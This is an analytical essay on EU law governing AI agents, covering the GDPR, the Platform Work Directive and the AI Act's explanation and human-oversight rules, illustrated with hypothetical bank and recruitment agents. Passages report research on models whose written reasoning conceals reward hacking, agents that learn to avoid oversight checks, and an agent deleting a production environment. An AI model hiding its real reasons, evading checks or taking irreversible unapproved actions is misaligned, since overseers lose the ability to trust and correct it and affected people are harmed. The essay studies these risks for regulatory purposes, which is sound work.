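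The judgments are limited as precedents for agents. They depended on what Uber had proved, so a company with better records might win with the same process. The court also held that the right to information about a decision's logic, in Article 15 of the GDPR, covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian authority, which had granted such a request even though the decision wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a bank can avoid both the prohibition and this duty to explain by adding a genuine reviewer, even if the agent did nearly all the work.

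Uber was also slow to comply after the drivers won. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had still not complied with the April decision. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

### The Platform Work Directive

For platform workers, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 directly answers some questions that the parties in the Uber cases had to argue under Article 22. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. The directive is best known for its presumption that platform workers are employees, which Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive* describes as rebuttable. Articles 10 and 11 set out the duties relevant to deactivation, which protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

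| When | What the platform must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Have a human take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that is equally harmful | 10(5) |
| By the day it takes effect | Give written reasons for such a decision, and also for refusing payment or changing someone's contractual status | 11(1) |
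| Within two weeks of a request for review | Send a precise, reasoned reply in writing | 11(2) |
| If the decision infringed the worker's rights | Correct it without delay and within two weeks at most, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible | 11(3) |
| At least every two years | Evaluate, with workers' representatives, how automated systems affect individual workers | 10(1) |

Article 10(5) is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions. A platform can't argue that automatic suspension is necessary for the contract or that the driver agreed to it. A human must make the decision. The article explicitly covers suspensions, so Uber's argument about brief suspensions would be weak.

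The Directive allows the human to use software. Article 11 provides for automated systems to "support" decisions of this kind, and Article 10(5) doesn't specify how much the human must add. A platform might therefore be tempted to employ someone to confirm whatever the software proposes. The natural response would be to apply the Amsterdam court's approach, though that court interpreted a different law. Article 10(2) helps a little. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the training and authority to override them, and it protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Without that protection, an employee might worry about losing her job if she rejected too many of the software's proposals.

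Neither Article gives workers a right to be heard before the decision. The platform may deliver its written reasons on the day the decision takes effect, so a driver can learn why she lost her account at the moment she loses it. If she is wrongly suspended, her only protection beforehand is the judgment of someone who doesn't know her, and her side of the story is considered only on review. After the decision, she can also ask for an explanation and talk to a contact person at the platform, who must have the authority to discuss the facts and reasons.

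The lists in the two Articles also differ. Refusing to pay for completed work always requires written reasons, but it requires a human decision only if it is as harmful as a suspension. Software could probably withhold a few euros, with the platform giving written reasons later, but a human would have to decide to withhold a month's earnings. Someone has to decide before the software runs which refusals are harmful enough to need a human decision.

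A directive binds member states and generally can't be enforced directly against a private company. If a state has missed the deadline, a driver must rely on Article 22 and existing national law, which the courts have to interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The practical burden on platforms may be modest, at least for account closures. Uber tells food couriers in France that a human always reviews anything that could lead to their account being deactivated.

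### From fixed triggers to an agent's own steps

The bank's customer is not a platform worker, so the Directive doesn't cover her. But its method suits agents, because Article 10(5) identifies the decisions that need a human by their effect on the worker, regardless of how the software reached them.

Uber's software followed set rules, such as suspending a driver whose rating fell below some level. An investigator could find the rule, see that no human reviewed cases before the suspension, and conclude that every suspension under that rule was solely automated. Uber could comply by adding a human review at that point. An agent has no such list of triggers. A bank's agent might freeze an account because of a payment pattern today and a phrase in an email tomorrow, and the bank can't place a reviewer on every path that might lead to a freeze.

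However an agent reasons, it can freeze an account only through a tool call, so the bank can place a check there. The bank decides which tools the agent gets and which calls must wait for approval. Under a rule in the style of Article 10(5), the calls that need approval would be those that restrict or close an account or cancel a large payment. In this respect, an agent may be easier to control than its unpredictability suggests, provided it has no other way to get the same result.

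An agent barred from one harmful action can often cause similar harm in another way. An agent that may not suspend a driver could offer her only the worst rides, and one that may not freeze an account could ask the customer for fresh identity documents every day. The Directive's phrase about equally harmful decisions is meant to cover such substitutes, but a filter on tool calls can't easily recognise them. A Dutch collective action raises a similar problem with existing software. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 when its systems assign rides to drivers and set the pay for each one, because these steps determine what work and income drivers can get. If a court agrees, companies will have to examine series of small automated steps as well as the major ones. The evaluation every two years under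 Article 10(1) of the Directive is better suited to finding such patterns than a reviewer who sees one step at a time, although it finds them late.

Uber also risks only some inflated fares if it delays a suspension for a human review, whereas a thief may empty a customer's account if her bank delays a freeze, so speed protects the customer herself. This is a real objection to applying Article 10(5) unchanged to banking. But as with the house deposit, a short automatic hold would usually be enough. Uber's temporary suspensions were harder to remedy than a hold on money, since a driver can't get back the hours she was unable to work.

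Enforcement will probably also be harder when AI agents make the decisions. The AP only had to describe two triggers to cover four years of Uber's conduct, and the 171 drivers could recognise that the same thing had happened to all of them. An agent may treat two similar customers differently for reasons neither can see, and each will think her case was a one-off.

This is likely to matter in recruitment, the subject of the European Data Protection Board's enforcement action for 2027. A driver locked out of an app knows at once, but a job applicant, like the nanny the parent's agent turned down, may never learn that software rejected her. Regulators who want to find out whether a human considered her application will have to ask the employer themselves.

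## Can people get a true explanation of what an agent did?

To contest what an agent did, a person usually needs to know why it did it. EU law gives people two rights to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already applies, and covers automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems, but it probably won't help anyone before December 2027. Both rights depend on the organisation running the agent being able to find out why the agent acted as it did, and research on language models gives reason to doubt that it can.

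### The €10 phone contract

The leading case on the GDPR right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough. The company still told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to enforce it because it thought the company had met its duty.

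CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna court hearing her case found signs that the company's explanation was false. The company had sent her a score indicating very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other people's results.

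The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. For profiling, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the company would have to explain the difference.

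A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. But it did not adopt the expert's list. CK can check whether the company holds correct data about her, but she may have to rely on a regulator or judge to check whether the explanation is true.

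Under the ruling, a company that uses an agent, such as a bank, can't refuse to explain a decision because the agent is too complicated. It also can't simply send the customer the agent's log, which would be the kind of step-by-step description that the CJEU found inadequate. The words "actually applied" mean that it can't offer a plausible explanation that nobody has checked, either.

It is harder to say what the bank should send instead. Dun & Bradstreet could look up its scoring method, even if it didn't want to share it. A bank can look up the instructions it gave its agent, the tools the agent could use and the limits on them, which make up much of the "procedure". But the step from a list of payments to the conclusion that a customer may be a fraudster happens inside a language model, and there may be no written principle behind it. Courts haven't yet decided what a company must do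 if it tries to find the reason and fails.

More than five years after a court ruled in her favour, CK was still in litigation over what the company had to tell her about a €10 contract.

### Does Article 86 cover an agent that acts alone?

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text of the AI Act's right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system whose use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

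Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants, which is one of the listed uses. The agent reads the applications, compares them with the job description and emails rejections to two hundred people. Nobody at the employer sees the rejections before they go out.

On a narrow reading, Article 86 doesn't cover these applicants. Its wording requires an output from the system and then a decision by the deployer, and here the deployer makes no decision. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, lists "decisions" among the outputs a system can produce, so a decision *on the basis of* the output would have to be a separate step. Article 26(11), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, explicitly includes systems that decide for themselves. It requires deployers to inform people about listed systems that "make decisions or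 assist in making decisions", a phrase Article 86 doesn't use.

On a broad reading, the rejections are the employer's decisions, because an agent is not a legal person and the employer chose to let it send them. The output is the agent's assessment of each applicant, and the rejection is the decision based on it. Article 26(11) can also support this reading, because it requires the employer to tell applicants that a system makes decisions about them. It would be odd if the employer could then refuse to explain a decision because no human had taken part in it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the purpose of the law and people's fundamental rights should determine how far the right to an explanation extends, though it doesn't discuss agents.

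The broad reading seems better because the narrow one would reward employers for removing their staff from the process. The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, which avoided a similar gap in legal protection, also supports the broad reading.

This choice matters less than it might seem, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If no human took a meaningful part in the rejections, the applicants will usually have the GDPR right. If a human did, that person's decision is the deployer's decision, and Article 86 applies even on the narrow reading. But an employer could argue both that a recruiter's glance at the shortlist means the process wasn't solely automated, so the GDPR right doesn't apply, and that the agent rejected everyone else by itself, so the employer made no decision under Article 86. A court should not accept both arguments about the same rejection.

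The two rights may also differ in content. Privacy Laws & Business, in an article co-written by two of Dun & Bradstreet's lawyers, describes Article 86 as more limited than the GDPR right. BEUC thinks the CJEU's account of a meaningful explanation also applies under the AI Act. It adds that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. When an agent acts alone, describing the system's role would only tell people that it did everything, so the value of the explanation depends largely on the "main elements of the decision".

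Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes one case, in which a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the automatic calculation of his fees. According to Privacy Laws & Business, the Bulgarian court also asked whether judges may demand the source code and the algorithm. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) thought in May that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet.

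Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that an amending law of July 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. While the proposal was under discussion, the Commission told member states, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 might formally apply in the meantime but would have no practical effect. This is because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

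The bank's customer may gain nothing from Article 86 even after that date. Annex III lists systems that assess creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. She will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Does a model's written reasoning reflect its reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a bank could save that text and send the customer a summary. Reed and colleagues warn that this reasoning needn't be true, even though it often reads like a good explanation. They base the warning on *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), a paper by Barez and colleagues. Researchers can test written reasoning by adding something that changes a model's behaviour and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

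In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained a model in six set-ups, each with a planted flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the set-ups its reasoning mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of cases.

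These models are now old, but Google reported a related problem in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google had accidentally applied an anti-shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which alone might have looked like better behaviour, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

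Google's accident should worry anyone who wants to use the law to get better explanations. If a supplier trains an agent to give reasons that customers and regulators find acceptable, the agent may learn to write those reasons while still acting on others. A legal duty to explain could therefore make the agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. It is safer to leave that reasoning alone during training, keep it for investigators and have someone else write the explanation.

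Written reasoning may still be useful despite these experiments. The researchers planted cues that a model could use without writing about them, whereas an agent working through a long task may need its notes to keep track of what it is doing. If the bank's agent wrote that the customer had received money from a known fraudster, an investigator should check whether she had. But notes that don't mention her religion are poor evidence that it played no part.

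If the bank asked the agent for its reasons only afterwards, the answer would be even less reliable than the reasoning saved at the time, because the agent would be working from the record of what happened, much as an outsider would.

### What a log can show

A log is a better source for what the agent did. A good one records each tool call, when the agent made it, whose account it affected, what information the agent had read by then and which permission allowed the call. With this log, the bank can prove that the agent froze the account eleven seconds after it received a fraud alert, and that no employee approved the freeze. But the bank can't prove that the agent froze the account because of the alert, since the agent had also read a year of payments and the customer's address.

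The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let deployers monitor the system's operation. Article 12 doesn't require them to help explain a decision to the person affected. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A company that uses a recruitment agent must therefore work out for itself which events are relevant.

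Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, although other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left the deployers' rule unchanged. Like the other duties for Annex III systems, that rule applies only from December 2027.

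Six months is short compared with how long disputes take. A customer may discover an entry in a fraud register only when another lender turns her down a year later, and CK's case lasted far longer than that. A company that deletes its logs after the minimum period may be unable to explain a decision it still has to defend. The GDPR may help, because it requires a controller to be able to show that it complied. A better rule in the AI Act would have linked the period to how long people have to bring a claim.

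The phrase "under their control" is another weak point. When an agent runs on a supplier's model and calls tools belonging to other companies, each company may hold part of the record. The bank may have the tool calls, the model supplier the written reasoning, and the register its own note of what it received. Reconstructing the ninety seconds requires combining these records, so the bank needs to have a contract giving it access to them in place before anything goes wrong.

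When people and an agent share the work, even a complete technical log can leave out what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs focus on inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal met the same problem when Uber could describe its review procedure but could not show what the reviewers had contributed.

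### Contesting a decision without knowing why

A customer who wants a decision reversed may not need the agent's true reason. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and learns what to change, such as paying off a debt before applying again. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong and needs evidence to overturn it. Most research on explainable AI has dealt with recourse.

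The paper models a lender that approves a loan if the applicant's probability of repaying is above a threshold. The lender doesn't know the true probability, so it estimates it with a model, using the data it holds about the applicant. If the model or the data are wrong, the lender's decision can be wrong even by the lender's own standards.

Common explanation methods reveal little about either. One, the counterfactual explanation, finds a very similar case that would have had a different outcome. Another, LIME, estimates how small changes in each piece of data push the result up or down. Suppose LIME shows that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan, which conflicts with her intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is right, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere among cases like hers, and its answer in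 her own case may still be correct.

This is a problem for the CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company could tell someone how different data would have changed the result, because that is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU said the main purpose of the GDPR right to an explanation is to let people contest automated decisions, but a company could follow the suggestion and still give a person little she could use to win her case.

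Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to change its mind.

- *Wrong data.* The lender used incorrect information, and the correct information would have produced a different decision. To find this out, people need to see the data used about them and try out a limited number of alternatives on the model.
- *Disagreement between equally good models.* A developer could usually have trained many models that perform equally well but differ on individual cases. If 70% of them would reject an applicant and 30% would accept her, then at least 30% of them are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. A lender that happened to choose one of these models has no good reason to be confident in the result.
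- *Evidence the model never considered.* A student accused of cheating can show her professor her drafts and handwritten notes. With good models, taking more evidence into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

The authors argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to such evidence. They admit that training extra models and answering every submission would be costly, and that letting people query a model may expose company secrets. But they respond that it may be questionable for a company to automate decisions at all if it can't support people who want to contest them.

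The paper is about models that turn a fixed set of data into a yes or no, so its proofs don't directly cover agents, but its ideas carry over fairly well. If a log records what the agent read, people can use it to find wrong data. Instead of comparing models, they can run the same agent on the same case many times, since it may act differently each time. If it cancels the transfer in 70 runs out of 100, and the case has one right answer, at least 30 runs reached the wrong result. A human reviewer can also consider new evidence without knowing how the agent reasoned.

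The first difficulty is that the paper assumes both sides want the correct answer, which it acknowledges is untrue of many disputes. The second is that a fraudster who could try out alternatives on the bank's agent would learn how to evade it. The bank can partly solve this by running the tests itself and letting the regulator check them.

The agent's reason also sometimes matters even if the result was defensible. If the agent treated the customer's surname as suspicious, that may be unlawful discrimination even if there was also good evidence of fraud. Neither the log nor her own documents would show this. The bank could test for it by rerunning the case with different surnames, which would give better evidence than the agent's own account.

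### What to tell the bank's customer

A useful explanation of the bank example might read as follows. The details are invented.

> On 3 March at 14:02 an automated system flagged your account for possible fraud. No employee reviewed this. Within ninety seconds the system lowered your credit limit, froze your current account, cancelled your transfer to the seller's lawyer and reported you to a fraud register. It had read your payments for the past year and a fraud alert about someone with a similar name. We have since repeated the process in 100 tests. The system cancelled the transfer in 70 of them, but in only 5 when we removed the alert. The alert was not about you. We have asked the register to delete its entry. You can ask us for the data we used, and send us anything you would like a member of staff to consider.

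This letter is short enough to meet the CJEU's requirement for a concise explanation. It explains what happened, whether a human was involved, which data the agent had and which fact mattered most. Because the alert was wrong data about the customer, the letter also gives her what she needs to challenge the decision successfully. It doesn't require her to understand how a language model works, or the bank to claim that it understands.

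The tests show that the alert made cancellation much more likely, but not that it was decisive on 3 March, when the agent may have followed one of the rarer paths. An honest letter to the customer should therefore describe the tests rather than claim to give the definitive reason. The tests still seem a reasonable basis for describing the principles "actually applied". The CJEU's approval of counterfactual explanations supports this view, although no court has ruled on it.

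To write such a letter, the bank has to prepare before the agent acts. It has to save the model version, the instructions and the customer's data as they stood at 14:02, and it needs simulated tools so that its tests don't freeze anyone's real account. If the supplier has since withdrawn that model version, the bank can test only a different one, and the results may not apply to the original.

The bank may also have grounds to leave something out. EU and national law can restrict the right to an explanation where necessary and proportionate to protect others, and a detailed account of what triggers a freeze would be useful to criminals. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though, a bank that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the regulator or court. The customer could then receive a shorter letter, while someone with access to the logs and test results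 checks that the letter is true.

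## What does the EU AI Act's human-oversight rule require of an agent?

The bank's customer would get an honest explanation only after she had lost the house. The AI Act provides for human oversight earlier, while a system is running. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to do so. These rules could have helped her only if they cover the bank's agent.

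### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues also conclude that the Act covers agents, because its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and for outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to state which types of AI they can assess.

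Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Outside regulated products such as medical devices, an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A bank that develops an agent and puts it into service for its own use is both provider and deployer, so its duties depend on its own description of the agent's purpose.

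The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep a system in the high-risk class even if a human reviewer were added, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission would also assess several agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. For example, an employer that used one agent to rank applications and another to send the rejections couldn't treat the second as a separate mail program. The Act does exempt some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

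### Why the bank's agent is probably outside

The bank told its agent to limit fraud losses, and Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes financial fraud detection (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the draft guidelines, the exception applies if fraud detection is the main intended use, even if the bank later uses the output to assess someone's creditworthiness.

The fraud-detection exception only removes systems from the credit-scoring entry, which doesn't cover freezing accounts or cancelling payments. Those two actions therefore don't bring the agent under the entry, even if they went well beyond *detecting* fraud. Going beyond detection matters most for the credit limit, since the draft counts credit-card limits among the essential services to which creditworthiness matters. But the agent seems to have lowered the limit because it suspected fraud, rather than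 because it doubted that the customer could repay.

The agent would be high-risk if its main job were to assess creditworthiness. Even then, Article 14 might not cover the other three actions. Under the draft, where a credit score serves several purposes, the compliance assessment should be limited to the high-risk purpose. On that approach, Article 14 could cover the credit limit but not the cancelled transfer.

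The law treats public benefits differently. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. The system is high-risk even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag can lead to delay or suspension. The bank's agent is not on the high-risk list, although it can suspend a customer's access to her money without any human taking part. Banks have good reasons to want fast fraud detection, which heavy duties might slow down. Those reasons support exempting software that raises an alarm, but they are much weaker support for exempting what an agent does afterwards.

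The Act's bans on manipulation and its transparency rules can still apply to an agent that isn't high-risk, but they don't require anyone to oversee it. The recruitment agent from the previous section is a better test of Article 14, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider either builds them into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The table shows when the main duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply relative to a single action, such as sending one rejection email.

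| Duty | When it operates | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Build in oversight measures, or identify them for the deployer | Before the system goes on sale or into service | 14(3) |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, and to monitor it | Before and during | 14(4)(a) |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Before and during | 14(4)(b) |
| Enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | Before the action if the agent waits, otherwise after | 14(4)(c) |
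| Enable overseers not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Before, during or after, depending on the design | 14(4)(d) |
| Enable overseers to intervene or stop the system in a safe state | During | 14(4)(e) |
| Have two people confirm a remote biometric identification | Before | 14(5) |
| Assign competent overseers | Before | 26(2) |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk and report serious incidents | During and after | 26(5) |

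The duty to help overseers notice "unexpected performance" can be hard to meet because, as Browne and colleagues argued, a reviewer may not know what is normal for an agent that keeps changing its methods. The law firm Bristows, drawing on work by Nannini and colleagues, adds that agents can change after deployment. Some changes are foreseen, such as choosing between tools on a documented list. Others come from further training on users' data, or from "drift", as when an agent's memory of past sessions gradually alters what it does. These changes may all look the same from outside. Through drift, the recruitment agent might remember which shortlists recruiters liked and start rejecting people with career breaks, though nobody had changed its instructions.

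Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This strong conclusion follows fairly directly from the duty to enable overseers to understand the agent, since they can't know its limits if it changes without their noticing. Providers can make drift traceable by keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, as Bristows recommends, and comparing its behaviour with the version they originally assessed. For some uses, clearing the memory after each case would be simpler.

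The clause on automation bias is weaker because it requires only that overseers can remain *aware* that they may rely too much on the system. It mentions in particular systems that inform or advise human decision-makers, but the recruitment agent sends its rejections without advising anyone first. Over-reliance would more likely mean that the overseer stops checking the rejections it has sent, and a warning in the manual might be enough to satisfy the clause.

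An overseer interpreting an agent's output faces the problem from the previous section, that the agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, and has less time to deal with it.

The power to override matters most for irreversible actions. An overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter can disregard an agent's recommendation to reject an applicant, but not a rejection email that the agent sent a second after reading the application. On a demanding reading, the provider must therefore build in a delay between the agent's decision and its action, at least where a correction would come too late. On a lenient reading, the word "or" means the provider can choose which of these powers to give the overseer, so a button that sends a second email withdrawing the rejection would be enough.

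The best argument for the lenient reading is that the drafters explicitly required prior approval when they wanted it. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's AI agent recognised a banned fan on camera, it would have to wait for both confirmations before turning him away, assuming other law allowed the stadium to use such a system. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

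Article 14 therefore contains no general duty to have a human approve an agent's actions in advance, but some providers may still need prior approval to comply. Oversight measures must match the risks and the agent's autonomy, and a power to reverse an action is useless when the action is irreversible. For irreversible actions, it seems better to read Article 14 as requiring prior approval, though no court has yet had to decide this.

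### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use. The people it assigns to oversight must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's text also lets deployers decide how to organise their staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures. Much therefore depends on the instructions. If they require a recruiter to release each batch of rejections, the employer has to arrange this. If they only recommend regular monitoring, the employer might have someone check a dashboard once a week.

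A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. It must immediately report any serious incident, which the Act defines to include serious harm to property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. These duties mostly protect people whose cases come later, since an agent can send two hundred rejections before anyone has reason to suspect the first.

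A financial institution subject to EU rules on its internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. Even if a bank's agent were high-risk, the AI Act would therefore leave routine monitoring to financial law, which may or may not require anyone to watch individual tool calls. Someone who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer and has no duties under Article 26.

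### Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it did

Article 14 refers to a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that halting an agent is harder than this implies, because agents act faster than people can follow and may leave no clear safe state to return to. They mention a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, after which a stop button would have been little use. The deletion caused a 13-hour regional outage in the company's cloud service.

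A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but a safe state is harder to define for an agent. If an employee had stopped the bank's agent after forty-five seconds, it would already have lowered the credit limit and frozen the account, but it would not have gone on to cancel the transfer. The halt would have been safe for the bank, but the customer might still have lost the house, because a frozen account may not be able to send money. The provider could instead design the stop function to lift any restrictions the agent had just imposed, but this might release money to a thief. Someone has to weigh these risks before the agent runs, and Article 14 doesn't specify how.

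An agent might also get around the person overseeing it. Nannini et al. and Bristows both point to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching a goal. If avoiding a check helps the model reach the goal, training may reward that too. Instructing an agent to ask permission before rejecting anyone is therefore a poor safeguard by itself, which is another reason to place checks on its tool calls. Bristows adds that when agents pass tasks to one another, people may never see the intermediate steps.

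Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when control over agents depends on technical tools such as anomaly detection and automated logging. This criticism is only partly fair. Paragraph 4 does list what a person should be able to understand, notice and do, but paragraph 1 sets a requirement for the system's design, and paragraph 3 lets the provider build measures into it. One such measure could be software that automatically holds an unusually large batch of rejections for a recruiter to check.

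Overseers may also take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. An employee watching the bank's agent would have had ninety seconds to understand and stop it, and the bank's records would list her as the person in charge. The bank might then blame her for the loss of the house. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers, but they don't stop an employer from disciplining her. Article 26 also lacks anything like the Platform Work Directive's protection for staff who override automated systems.

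The requirement that oversight be *effective* gives her some defence. If she had no realistic chance to prevent the cancellation, that is evidence that the provider designed the system badly or that the bank failed to support her. A regulator who asked what she could have done in the time available would be less likely to accept her name in a log as proof of oversight.

### Can approval before the action solve this?

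These criticisms are strongest against an agent that acts freely while someone watches. Article 14 doesn't require that arrangement, and a provider can make the agent wait for approval before some actions. Bristows suggests matching the check to how risky and reversible each type of action is. Routine actions would run automatically and leave a record, more significant ones would go to a named approver, and the most serious or irreversible ones would need sign-off or be blocked. The recruitment agent could read and rank applications without approval, and perhaps send interview invitations, while a recruiter reviewed each rejection before it went out.

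This reply is convincing about what Article 14 *allows*, but it is less certain that Article 14 requires it, because the text doesn't list the actions that need approval. Bristows also warns that if people must approve every step, busy teams will approve requests without properly checking them. A provider therefore has to require few enough approvals that someone can consider each one seriously.

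Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving a decision and overseeing a system are different roles. They call a human "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if it produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If the employee is at lunch, a rejection waits for her when she is in the loop but goes out when she is on the loop. An older scale of automation put the two roles at adjacent levels. At one level the computer acts if a human approves, and at the next it gives her a limited time to veto.

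They use this distinction to compare the GDPR with the AI Act. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR applies depending on whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a human can oversee the system effectively. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it has formally taken part but hasn't overseen the system. A well-prepared supervisor with a working veto may protect applicants better, even though she takes no part in most decisions.

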